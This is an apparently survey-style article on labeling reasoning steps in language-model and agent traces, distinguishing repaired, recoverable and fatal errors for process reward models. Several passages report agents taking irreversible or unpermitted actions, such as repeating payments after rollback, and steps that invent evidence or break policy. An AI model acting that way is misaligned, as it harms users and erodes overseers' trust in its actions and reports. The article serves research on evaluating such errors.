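# Distinguishing recoverable from fatal errors when labeling reasoning steps

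## How reasoning steps are labeled, and what a first-error label leaves out

Step labeling means marking each step of a language model's written reasoning as right or wrong, instead of grading only the final answer. It began with mathematics, where a model writes out a solution line by line, and it also applies to agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. Models often make a mistake partway through a problem. Sometimes the mistake ruins the answer, and sometimes the model notices and corrects it a few lines later. Marking the step "wrong" doesn't show which happened. Labels that distinguish recoverable from fatal errors have to record this difference, and that depends a good deal on how the labeler treats the steps after the mistake.

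### Traces, steps and the models that score them

A trace is the full written record of a model's work on one problem, including, for an agent, the actions it took and the results it saw. A step is any unit of the trace that gets its own label, and researchers choose where to divide the trace. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) counted each line of a solution as a step, including the line with the final answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some models put a blank line after every short formula while others ran several pieces of logic into one long paragraph, so they had a language model divide all the solutions again before anyone labeled them. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used smaller units, down to single clauses where necessary. They split "Therefore,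 x should be 17, but I should double-check" into two units because the first half calculates and the second half plans a check. This matters for studying errors and repairs because a claim and the doubt about it can share a sentence.

Much of the demand for step labels comes from process reward models, which score each step of a trace. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one at OpenAI from GPT-4 by training it to predict the label a person gave each step. They scored a whole solution by multiplying together the predicted probabilities that each step is correct, so one step with a low probability lowers the score of the whole solution. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. The solutions chosen this way were correct on 78.2% of a held-out set of competition problems.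 On exam questions newer than its training data, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether the final answer was right.

The same scores can guide a step-by-step search or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model rewarded by step scores averaged 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded only for correct final answers.

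Step labels are also useful for auditing, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. In one example from Uesato and colleagues, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct number of face masks. Such errors are more common on hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level set. The solutions came from twelve open models from around 2024, and newer models may do better.

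Step labels come from people, from sampled continuations, or from a language model acting as judge. Having people read solutions and mark each step is slow and expensive. PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues released, took about 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. With sampling, a model finishes the problem several times from a given step, and the label reflects how often it gets the right answer. A judge model receives the problem and the steps with instructions to mark them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that automatically generated step labels can be worse than both human labels and the judgments of language models, though filtering for consensus helps.

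### Labeling up to the first error

Labeling usually stops at the first mistake, a practice that goes back to the early hand-labeled sets. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. They counted every step before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Although the definition mentions undoing a step, the labels cannot record when a model does so.

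PRM800K handles the steps after the first error differently. Labelers marked each step positive, neutral (correct and easy to verify, but no progress toward the solution) or negative. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, labeling stopped at the first negative step, so later steps received no labels. Lightman and colleagues say they did this partly to allow a clean comparison with outcome supervision. On a wrong solution, both methods show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Further labels would have given process supervision a still larger advantage in information. They also wanted to keep labeling costs similar for the two methods, since finding the first mistake is enough to establish that a solution is wrong. Neither reason implies that the later steps are bad.

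ProcessBench tests how well models find errors in 3,400 solutions. For each solution, the model must name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. The labels stop at the first error because later ones would be hard to define. If a step calculates x = 2 where the right value is 3, and the next steps apply flawless algebra to the 2, a labeler could defend marking those next steps either correct or incorrect. Zheng and colleagues reasonably call such cases "ambiguous or debatable". *MR-GSM8K*, an earlier benchmark by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), also has annotators find the first wrong step and explain the error in it.

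Labeling only the first error made sense for the solutions of that time. Those in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, depending on the subset, and few run past fifteen. The models that wrote them seldom went back over their own work. If a model never revises, a mistake in step 2 carries through to the end, and labeling steps 3 to 7 would add little except the ambiguity about x. Stopping at the first error also saves labelers time and limits them to the label they can best defend.

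Papers from 2026 still use the first-error convention. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses ProcessBench and a similar collection, DeltaBench, as its reference points for finding the earliest error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds the convention into its mathematics. It labels prefixes, where a prefix is the trace from its start through a given step, and counts a prefix as erroneous if it contains any logical error. Every extension of an erroneous prefix is therefore also erroneous, so the label can change from "no error" to "error" but never back.

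### One problem, two traces

For example, if pens are sold at 3 for $2, what do 12 pens cost after 25% off? Twelve pens are 4 groups of 3, which cost $8, and taking 25% off leaves $6.

Trace A gets there by a detour. The table gives its five steps, with the labels that three conventions assign to them.

| Step of trace A | Stop at the first error | Everything after it wrong | Credit for the repair |
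|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 pens are 4 groups | + | + | + |
| 2. Each group costs $3, so $12 | − | − | − |
| 3. 25% off leaves $9 | no label | − | − |
| 4. Wait, a group costs $2, so $8 | no label | − | + |
| 5. 25% off leaves $6 | no label | − | + |

Trace B has the same steps 1 to 3, stops there, and answers $9.

PRM800K stops labeling at the first error, while Uesato and colleagues mark every step after it wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) marks a later step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, but counts the step that corrects the mistake as right. All three conventions agree about steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is a small version of the x = 2 problem. A quarter off $12 is $9, so the arithmetic is correct but the result is useless.

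If labeling stops at the first error, traces A and B both get the labels + −, even though A ends in the right answer and B in the wrong one. If every step after the error is marked wrong, B gets + − − and A's labels differ only in being longer. Only crediting the repair gives A a final plus and B a final minus.

This affects best-of-N selection. Suppose a process reward model has learned these labels perfectly and gives step 2 a 5% chance of being correct. Under the product rule, neither trace can then score above 5%. Because the model reads from left to right, it scores the shared steps identically in both traces. Trace A's score is then multiplied by two more probabilities, neither above one, so it can't exceed trace B's. A selector using this rule would rank the wrong answer above the right one, or at best rank them equally. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking each solution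 on the score of its last step.

### What goes missing when models revise

Trace A would have been unusual in 2022 but is ordinary now, because reasoning models, which write at length before answering, check and revise as they go. Lee and colleagues analyzed 1,260 traces from five models and counted, per trace, about 19 local checks of something the model had just written and about six checks of a completed answer. These counts don't measure errors, since a model may well check a step that was correct. But when a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, the correction was more likely than the original to be sound and more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. In the reasoning models, most of the erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. A first-error label on such a trace may well mark a step that the model went on to discard.

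*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models recover from mistakes inserted into their reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on competition problems. The R1 models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of the grade-school cases, but in 55% to 78% they gave the right answer while leaving the mistake uncorrected in the text. An inserted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so these figures don't estimate natural recovery rates. They do show that a model can still reach the right answer when its reasoning contains an error.

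Process reward models are less accurate on solutions that contain a corrected error. Yang and colleagues assembled two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model had made an error and corrected it. They then asked three public process reward models whether each solution was correct. Accuracy fell from 0.98 on the first set to 0.88 on the second for the best model, from 0.93 to 0.59 for another, and from 0.79 to 0.27 for Math-Shepherd. First-error labels cannot explain the whole drop, because Math-Shepherd was trained on labels derived from sampled continuations. Its result fits Yang and colleagues' broader explanation that these models had seen too few solutions in which an error is made and then corrected.

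PRM800K was unlikely to supply them. Its labels stop at the first negative step, and Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed labelers convincing solutions with wrong final answers, reasonably expecting a scorer to learn most from the mistakes that fool it. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer. This selection would usually have favored trace B over trace A, which reaches $6.

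Yang and colleagues trained one scorer on complete labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. When the scorers chose the best of eight answers to each of 500 competition problems, the one with complete labels was right 78.6% of the time and the truncated one 76.4%. Part of that gap came from the truncated scorer having fewer labels. When it was given extra solutions to make up the number, it caught up on this test. It stayed behind on the harder AIME 2024 contest, but only by one or two problems out of 30. Labels beyond the first error are therefore worth collecting, especially when solutions are scarce, but there is still little evidence that they teach a scorer something it could not learn from more first-error data.

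The labels can also be inconsistent, and more data does not fix this. Jia and colleagues train on final answers alone, treating a trace as error-free when its answer is right. Under this scheme, trace A is erroneous by definition because of step 2, but error-free because its answer of $6 is right. They restrict their main argument to reasoning without self-correction, and state that the method extends to reflection and backtracking through a simple transformation. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object to the assumption because a later step may correct an error, so a correct outcome does not make every earlier step valid. But they also take their human step labels from PRM800K, which shows how hard the convention is to avoid when it has shaped the available data.

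Giving credit for the repair changes what a plus means. For Uesato and colleagues, a plus on step 4 would mean that nothing has gone wrong so far, which is not true of trace A. For Yang and colleagues, it means the reasoning is back on track. Pooling the two kinds of data without converting them will train a scorer on contradictory marks for the same step.

Even the more generous labels leave out the model's chance of noticing its mistake. All three conventions give step 2 a minus in both traces, and the credit goes to step 4, which trace B never reaches. But the two traces are identical through step 3, so if one model wrote both, it had the same chance of noticing the mistake after step 3 in each.

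## What it means for an error to be recoverable

Researchers use the word "recoverable" for at least four different properties of an error, and each needs its own evidence. They correspond to four questions about a trace that has just gone wrong:

1. Repair: does a later step of this trace correct the error or abandon it?
2. Prefix value: how likely is this solver to succeed if it continues from here?
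3. Solvability: could any solver still succeed from here?
4. Dependence: does the final result rest on the error?

Whether an error was repaired is a fact about one finished trace. For agents, *When to Intervene?* (2026) defines self-recovery as resolving an error through the agent's own later reasoning and actions, including built-in retries, without outside help. The agent does not have to mention the error. For example, an agent might establish that one product is over budget and another fits, but keep switching between the two pages. If it then goes ahead with the second product, it has recovered, even though no single step shows when it recognized the problem.

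Prefix value is a probability. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define it for coding agents in a form that also suits mathematics:

V(h) = Pr[success | h, π, b]

Here h is the prefix, π is the solver (the model together with its prompts, tools and sampling settings), and b is the remaining budget, which for their agents is a number of steps. Before the first step, V is the solver's ordinary pass rate on the problem. After the last step, it is 1 or 0. An error is recoverable for this solver if V is still substantial once the error is in the prefix.

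Solvability is judged by what the best possible solver could do, rather than the actual solver. A result depends on an error if it would change once the error was corrected and every later step was updated to follow from the correction.

An error is fatal if no later step repairs it and a wrong final result depends on it. An error can be both recoverable and fatal.

Published definitions often substitute one question for another. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) have annotators look for the "first unrecoverable failure", but a finished trace shows only that the agent did not recover. By contrast, in *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) call an error unrecoverable only in the sense that they observed no recovery. *CORRECT* (2025) describes decisive errors as ones that make success impossible, which concerns solvability, but its formula tests dependence, meaning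 whether replacing the step with a correct one would turn failure into success. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) counts a failed trace as "locally recoverable" if at least one new continuation from the last sound segment before the error succeeds. More than 20% of failures met that test. Meeting it shows that the model could have avoided the error, but not whether it could have recovered after making it.

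### The same error in traces A and B

In the pen problem, traces A and B both claim in step 2 that a group of pens costs $3 when it actually costs $2. Suppose the same solver wrote both traces, gets this problem right 90% of the time, and succeeds 40% of the time when it continues from step 2. The table shows how V might change. The figures are invented.

| Point in the trace | V in trace A | V in trace B |
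|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After step 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After step 2 (the error) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After step 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Next | 0.95 (corrects the price) | 0 (answers $9) |
| End | 1 (answers $6) | 0 |

The columns agree through step 3 because the traces are identical up to that point. If the solver ran a hundred times from step 2, about forty runs would succeed, like trace A, and about sixty would fail, like trace B. The error in step 2 is therefore recoverable in both traces, even though the solver repaired it in A and failed because of it in B. A labeler who calls it "unrecoverable" in trace B is describing only how that run ended.

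Shen and colleagues measure the loss at each step as V before the step minus V after it. These drops add up to the starting value minus the outcome, because the intermediate values cancel. In trace B the drops are 0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.9. Step 2 accounts for a bit over half of the loss, and answering without a check accounts for a third. The correction in trace A is a recovery, so its drop is negative, at −0.65. Step 3 loses a little in both traces because it takes the solver one step further along the wrong line.

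The minimum V at which an error still counts as recoverable is a choice. Shen and colleagues treat a run as lost from the earliest step after which they can be statistically confident that V stays below 0.15. A low V should also be compared with its value at the start of the run. Their main agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of 150 tasks, and on those tasks V was probably close to zero before the agent had done anything wrong.

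### Errors that the result does not rest on

Some errors do no harm even if they are never corrected. Suppose a third trace says "12 pens are 4 groups, and 4 is a prime number", then correctly reaches $6. No later step corrects or uses the false remark. If the trace also got the price wrong and answered $9, the remark would still not be fatal, because the wrong price caused the failure. A correct answer can also depend on an error. A solver that wrongly prices the pens at $12 and then takes off 50% instead of 25% gets $6, and correcting only one of these mistakes would make the answer wrong.

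In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved in several steps, altered one step, cut the trace there and made the model continue. Of 21,238 continuations, 45.3% reached the right answer while ignoring the altered step, 26.9% explicitly corrected it, and 27.8% followed it to a wrong answer. On grade-school problems the model ignored the altered step 94.5% of the time. The split between ignoring and correcting depends heavily on how the judge model's instructions define the two, so only the 27.8% figure is firm. Errors that models make on their own can also leave the answer right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 237 physics traces reached a correct answer despite a reasoning error.

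To say that a failure depended on an earlier error is to make a causal claim, which reading the trace can only suggest. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They ask for a rerun in which the same agent continues from the same restored state, with only the suspected part of its history changed.

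Such a rerun can still mislead if too much of the old trace stays in place. If someone corrects step 2 of trace B to $8 but leaves "25% off leaves $9" below it, the solver may well answer $9 again, and step 2 will look harmless. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy. In the vast majority of cases, changing or deleting a single step and leaving the rest intact made no meaningful difference to whether the model could reach the answer. Testing whether an answer depends on an error therefore requires the solver to regenerate everything after the error.

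### Starting again, and actions that rule it out

A solver that reasons only in text can recover from any mistake by starting again, provided it has enough room left and has not yet submitted an answer. An ideal solver would always do so. Every error in a mathematical trace is therefore recoverable in principle, so we cannot distinguish errors by whether the problem can still be solved.

This difficulty affects the formal definition in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. Trace A ends in the right answer and contains the claim that a group costs $3, so the claim counts as correct. The definition works only for solvers that never revise earlier steps.

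Errors in text become fatal because of the solver's habits and budget. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed traces that Qwen3-4B had written on the AIME 2026 contest, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the traces it shows, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but at some point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low, even though nothing in the text stopped the model from starting over. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes the same habit: when the first three quarters of a trace were flawed, the regenerated ending typically continued along a similar wrong line, sometimes to a different wrong answer. It illustrates this with a single flawed trace, so it gives little evidence of how common the pattern is.

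Agents are different because they act on something outside the text. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) puts the contrast simply: a chatbot's mistake is a misstatement that the user can discard, while the same mistake by an agent with tools can change the world in ways that nobody can reverse. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state accordingly. Its context can always go back to an earlier point. The outside world can go back only as far as the agent's actions allow, and they sort those actions into four classes:

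- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file or querying a database, change nothing and need no undoing.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the situation acceptable. An agent can send a correction after a wrong email, or cancel a booking for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Settling a payment belongs here, and so does deleting data that has no backup.

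Their theory is about users who change their minds partway through a task, but it also applies to an agent that takes an action the task never allowed. If the action is irreversible and conflicts with the goal, no continuation can fully meet the goal, even with a better model or planner. Both conditions are necessary, since paying the right invoice is irreversible but does not conflict with the goal. Whether an error is compensable depends on how the task defines success. A wrong email followed by an apology may pass one test and fail another.

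In automated planning, the state that the harmful action leads to is called a dead end, meaning a state from which no solution exists. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) finds all dead ends with an algorithm that rules out any action that might lead to a known dead end, marks every state that no longer has a path to the goal, and repeats until nothing changes. This requires a complete model of what each action can do, which nobody has for an agent working on a live computer system. Judging whether such an agent's task is still solvable therefore means examining what particular actions changed and whether those changes can be reversed.

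A run can also continue for some time after it has become hopeless. In a toy environment in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), an agent that has entered a dead end may take many more steps, none of which can help, before it reaches the square that ends the run. Zhao and colleagues found a similar delay in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, 12 for the last chance of recovery that the annotators could see, and 16 for the first visible sign of failure. Since their "unrecoverable" means only that no recovery followed, some of those runs may have been salvageable well after step 12.

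Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint does not guarantee recovery from an error. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent restored by current rollback frameworks can repeat actions it had already committed, including payments. The payment remains in the bank's records after the rollback removes it from the agent's context.

Fully reversible damage can still lower V a great deal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE experiment, in which agents fixed a series of bugs in one code base. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the experimenters reset the code to a correct state each time, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), three coding agents failed 62% to 81% of the time when they started from an inherited state on tasks they had completed from a clean start. Some of those failures may have nothing to do with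 the inherited work, because an agent that completes a task once won't complete it every time. Code edits are reversible, and a patient programmer could presumably have undone most of the edits the agents inherited.

### How V depends on the solver and the budget

Whether an error is recoverable can depend on the solver. Jia and Mu altered reasoning steps and had three small models continue from them. On hard reasoning tasks, Gemma-2-9B followed the altered step to a wrong answer 40.9% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 65.5%, and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, the only reasoning model of the three, 16.8%. Each model continued problems it had solved itself, and the DeepSeek sample left out short traces, so the ordering is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

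A solver is also better at continuing its own kind of reasoning. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), models that continued a partial solution from another model family often failed to keep the reasoning correct, even when the first model was confident. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that the usefulness of a partial trace depends on the receiving model's competence and on whether it can keep reasoning or must answer immediately. In the pen problem, a solver that had to answer right after step 2 would almost certainly apply the discount to $12 and say $9. If it could write three more lines, it would have a fair chance of catching the error in the price.

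Whether an error is recoverable also depends on the agent's tools. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) finds the earliest step at which the evidence contradicts an agent's plan and rewrites the run from there. This helped less on open-ended research questions than on planning tasks. Failures on the research questions usually occurred because the agent had never retrieved the evidence it needed, and querying the same tools again returned the same results.

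Shen and colleagues tested the effect of the step budget. Their agents had 100 steps per task, so a continuation from step 60 normally had 40 left. On ten failed runs, they gave every continuation the full 100 steps and again located the largest drop in V. The drop stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four. With a weaker agent, it moved later in all ten. That agent ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, so V hardly distinguished tasks it could no longer solve from tasks it had no time to finish. An error label based on V is incomplete unless it specifies the solver and the budget for which it holds.

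### Two sides that label different things

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) regard this dependence as a defect. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, they argue that the correctness of a step is intrinsic to the reasoning and should not vary with the solver. A success rate from sampled continuations does vary, and they say this mislabels steps in two ways. A wrong step gets a high score when the solver later corrects itself, and a right step gets a low score when the solver later fails. Step 2 of the pen traces, with its V of 0.40, is an example of the first kind. It is false no matter which solver continues from it, because the problem says that three pens cost $2.

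*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead argues for the solver-relative quantity, rewarding a step by how much it changes the solver's chance of success, because a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. The paper also recommends choosing the solver with care. A very strong solver can succeed from any step, and a very weak one fails from nearly all of them. In both cases V hardly changes, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad. The best solver for scoring lies in between, and may be weaker than the model that learns from the scores.

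*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of success from the prefix ending with that step. Shen and colleagues are concerned with control, in which a program decides whether an agent should continue or restart. That decision depends on what the particular agent can still do in its remaining steps, which intrinsic correctness does not measure. An agent may be about to catch a false statement, or it may have too few steps left to finish even though its recent steps are all sound.

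Both positions are right about what they describe. As Shen and colleagues put it, "The curve measures the agent, the judge measures the text." Correctness is a property of a claim, while V is a property of a particular solver's situation.

The method of Xie and colleagues shows how the two are related. They have a language model check every successful continuation for a later step that corrects the step under test. If it finds one, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In terms of V, this splits the chance of success in two:

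V(h) = Pr[success by correcting the step] + Pr[success without correcting it]

Their filter removes the first term, which is the solver's chance of repairing the error. After step 2 of the pen traces, that term accounts for nearly all of the 0.40, so the label falls to about zero. This is right for a correctness label, but a recoverability label needs to keep that term. For one solver, the filter raised agreement with PRM800K's human correctness labels from 61% to 71%. It doesn't help with correct steps after which a weak solver fails, because there is no later correction to detect.

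Confusion arises when a model is trained on one quantity and tested on the other. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. On its F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, Xie and colleagues report 31.5 for Math-Shepherd, which was trained on whether sampled continuations succeed, and 61.9 for GPT-4o acting as a judge. Part of that gap is presumably sampling noise, but part of it arises because Math-Shepherd learned to predict eventual success rather than step correctness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the literature uses "process reward model" for both kinds of scorer. A single model can learn both quantities if the two kinds of label are kept separate. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one this way, with correctness labels from a judge model and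 value labels from continuations.

Which label makes the better training signal remains in dispute and may depend on the use. Setlur and colleagues report that searching with their progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model. Xie and colleagues used scorers to choose the best of eight answers, and the chosen answers were right 75.9% of the time with their full method, compared with 71.5% with unfiltered sampled labels. The two studies made different comparisons, so neither result is evidence against the other.

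### Evidence for each question

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What that evidence is blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Repair: does a later step correct or abandon the error? | The later steps of the same trace | How likely the repair was; corrections that the solver never wrote down |
| Prefix value: how likely is this solver to succeed from here? | Fresh continuations from the prefix, with the same solver and the same remaining budget | Whether the step is true; what another solver or a larger budget would achieve |
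| Solvability: could any solver still succeed from here? | In text, whether any budget remains and no answer has gone in; for an agent, what its actions changed and whether anything can undo them | Whether the actual solver would find the way back |
| Dependence: does the final result rest on the error? | Reruns with the error corrected and everything after it written afresh, including any change the error made to the outside world | Whether the solver could have repaired the error unaided; with only a few reruns, the part played by luck |

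## Marking repaired and fatal errors by hand

Anyone with a finished trace can check whether a later step repaired an error, and can often judge whether the final result depends on the error. Doing this consistently over hundreds of traces requires rules for how much text gets one label, when a tentative idea counts as an error, and what evidence justifies calling an error repaired or fatal. Published datasets use different rules, so labels with the same name can mean different things.

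### Steps or sections

Annotators can label every line of a short solution, but reasoning models write too much for that. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from early reasoning models. The traces average about 4,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest has more than 13,000. He and colleagues cut each trace at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. Traces have 2 to 53 sections, with an average of 16. Labeling every small step would have been much harder, and many of the steps contributed little.

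Repairs are hard to track by section because an error and its correction can fall in the same one. All five steps of trace A, the pen solution that prices a group at $3 and then corrects it to $2, could easily form a single section. If annotators recorded only whether a section contains an error, trace A would get the same mark as trace B, which never corrects the price. He and colleagues reduce this problem by having annotators record step numbers as well. For a section with an error, the annotator gives the step where the error occurs, explains it and writes a correction. If the section contains a reflection, a passage where the model reconsiders its earlier work, the annotator also gives the step where the reflection begins.

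Agents have a more natural unit, the action. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts each message the agent writes as one step and uses tool results and user messages as evidence for judging it. It contains 8,509 labeled steps from 1,000 traces. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, treating each executed command as a step and assigning it to one of five stages: checking the environment, installing software, inspecting the code, patching it, and verifying the patch.

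Locating an error is easier when the steps are large. The AgentRx benchmark by Barke and colleagues contains 170 failed agent runs, including runs of Flash, an agent that handles incidents in cloud services. They took Flash's steps from the troubleshooting guide it follows, so its median run has only three steps, each containing about eight smaller ones. Their automated judge found the annotated step in 82.5% of Flash runs, but in only about 36% of runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks whose median run has 33 steps. The tasks also differ, but a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time.

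### When a tentative idea counts as an error

A solver that writes "a group costs $3" has made an error, but one that writes "suppose a group costs $3" and drops the idea a line later was only exploring. Many cases fall in between, because a solver can start with a guess and gradually come to treat it as true.

In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators could mark a step as an error only if they cited explicit evidence, such as a task constraint that the step violates, an observation that it contradicts, or another claim in the trace that it conflicts with. The study rejected vague reasons such as "the agent seems off-track". Annotators also had to judge the agent's reasoning as written, without filling gaps from their own knowledge of the task.

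An annotator can mark "Each group costs $3" as an error by quoting it alongside the problem's "3 for $2", which it contradicts. "Maybe a group costs $3?" only raises a possibility, so it doesn't contradict the problem. If the solver then takes 25% off $12 without checking the guess, the error begins at the first step that relies on it.

Agents explore by acting, and an action that gets nowhere can look just like a mistake. Fan and colleagues use three labels to separate them:

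- +1 for a step that is correct and moves the task forward. This includes a step that identifies an earlier error and takes the right corrective action.
- 0 for a reasonable step with little effect on progress, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error page, repeating a plan, or trying something whose outcome is unclear.
- −1 for a step that is wrong or counterproductive, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without changing strategy.

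They added the 0 to avoid penalizing necessary searching, since agents often have to find out by trial and error what an environment allows. Under these definitions, a search that returns nothing may get a 0, but repeating the same search unchanged gets a −1.

The 0 label covers redundant remarks as well as exploratory steps, but an exploratory step that turns up something useful gets a +1. The 0 label also differs from the neutral label in PRM800K, which only correct steps can receive. An annotator who needs to know which steps were tentative has to mark them separately.

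Neutral steps make up only 2.6% to 10.2% of steps, depending on the task set and whether the run succeeded. The two model judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail both mislabeled neutral steps more often than other steps, usually as correct. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a step's usefulness often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses or ignores what a search found.

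Human annotators also need an instruction about hindsight. Fan and colleagues prompted model judges to consider only what the agent knew at that point. DeltaBench's usefulness tag depends on whether a section helps lead to the right answer, which an annotator can only know from the rest of the trace. The rule against hindsight is better for deciding whether a step was an error, because a sensible search that found nothing was not a mistake when the agent made it.

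Barke and colleagues do not use a neutral label. Their annotators mark a failure wherever the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome, which includes a lot of exploration. In one Magentic-One run they marked 22 failures, most of them repeated attempts to find information for a particular date or to get it by email. The 295 failures marked across the 44 Magentic-One runs are therefore not a count of errors. Marking this much does little harm in AgentRx, because annotators then decide which failure mattered.

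Li and colleagues handle exploration differently depending on how the run ended. In a run that passes its tests, annotators mark redundant steps and "trial-and-error" steps, which the agent later reverted or replaced, such as a wrong patch that the correct fix overwrites. If the agent applied that patch believing it was right, it made an error and then repaired it, so the trial-and-error label mixes repaired errors with exploration. In a failed run, annotators label wrong steps as incorrect and default to that label for ambiguous steps, such as a partly correct patch. The same patch could therefore be labeled trial-and-error in one run and incorrect in another because of what happened afterward. Anyone using such labels to study which errors agents recover from should first relabel both kinds of run under one rule.

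### Steps that depend on an error

Fan and colleagues assign −1 to every step that depends on an earlier error, until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves on to a subtask that doesn't depend on it. Trace A gets + − − + + under both this rule and the convention of Yang and colleagues.

A return to +1 can mean that the agent repaired its error, or only that it moved on to a step the error didn't affect. Suppose an airline agent books a flight for the wrong day, confirms the booking, and then correctly answers a question about baggage. The customer still has the wrong flight, but the labels are −1, −1, +1, the same as if the agent had noticed the wrong day and changed the booking. Annotators who want to record repairs should note why the labels became positive again.

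The number of −1 labels also depends on how long the agent keeps going after a mistake. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five agents Fan and colleagues tested, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high proportion of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before adding more wrong steps. Counting errors rather than wrong steps avoids this distortion. The program Qi and colleagues built to find critical errors counts this way, grouping steps that repeat the same wrong commitment into one error.

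There is limited evidence that the dependence rule makes labels more useful. Fan and colleagues had three models judge eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web and file tools, and used the judgments to pick one attempt. When they replaced the dependence rule with instructions to judge each step independently, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with the third. These percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, which would make the differences seven, three and two tasks. The labels also came from models, so the test is weak evidence of how the rule affects human annotators.

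### Deciding what became of each error

In Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed runs by multi-agent systems, annotators name the agent and the step responsible for each failure. As Qi and colleagues describe the definition, a step is decisive if correcting its action would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the rest of the run unfolding correctly. If several steps qualify, annotators pick the earliest. They judge this by reading, without rerunning anything.

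Which step counts as decisive depends on what "unfolding correctly" means. If it means that the agent does everything right from that point on, fixing almost any error would rescue the run, including one the agent later repaired itself, so the earliest decisive step would usually be the first error. If it means that the agent continues as it normally would, the annotator has to predict how an unobserved run would go.

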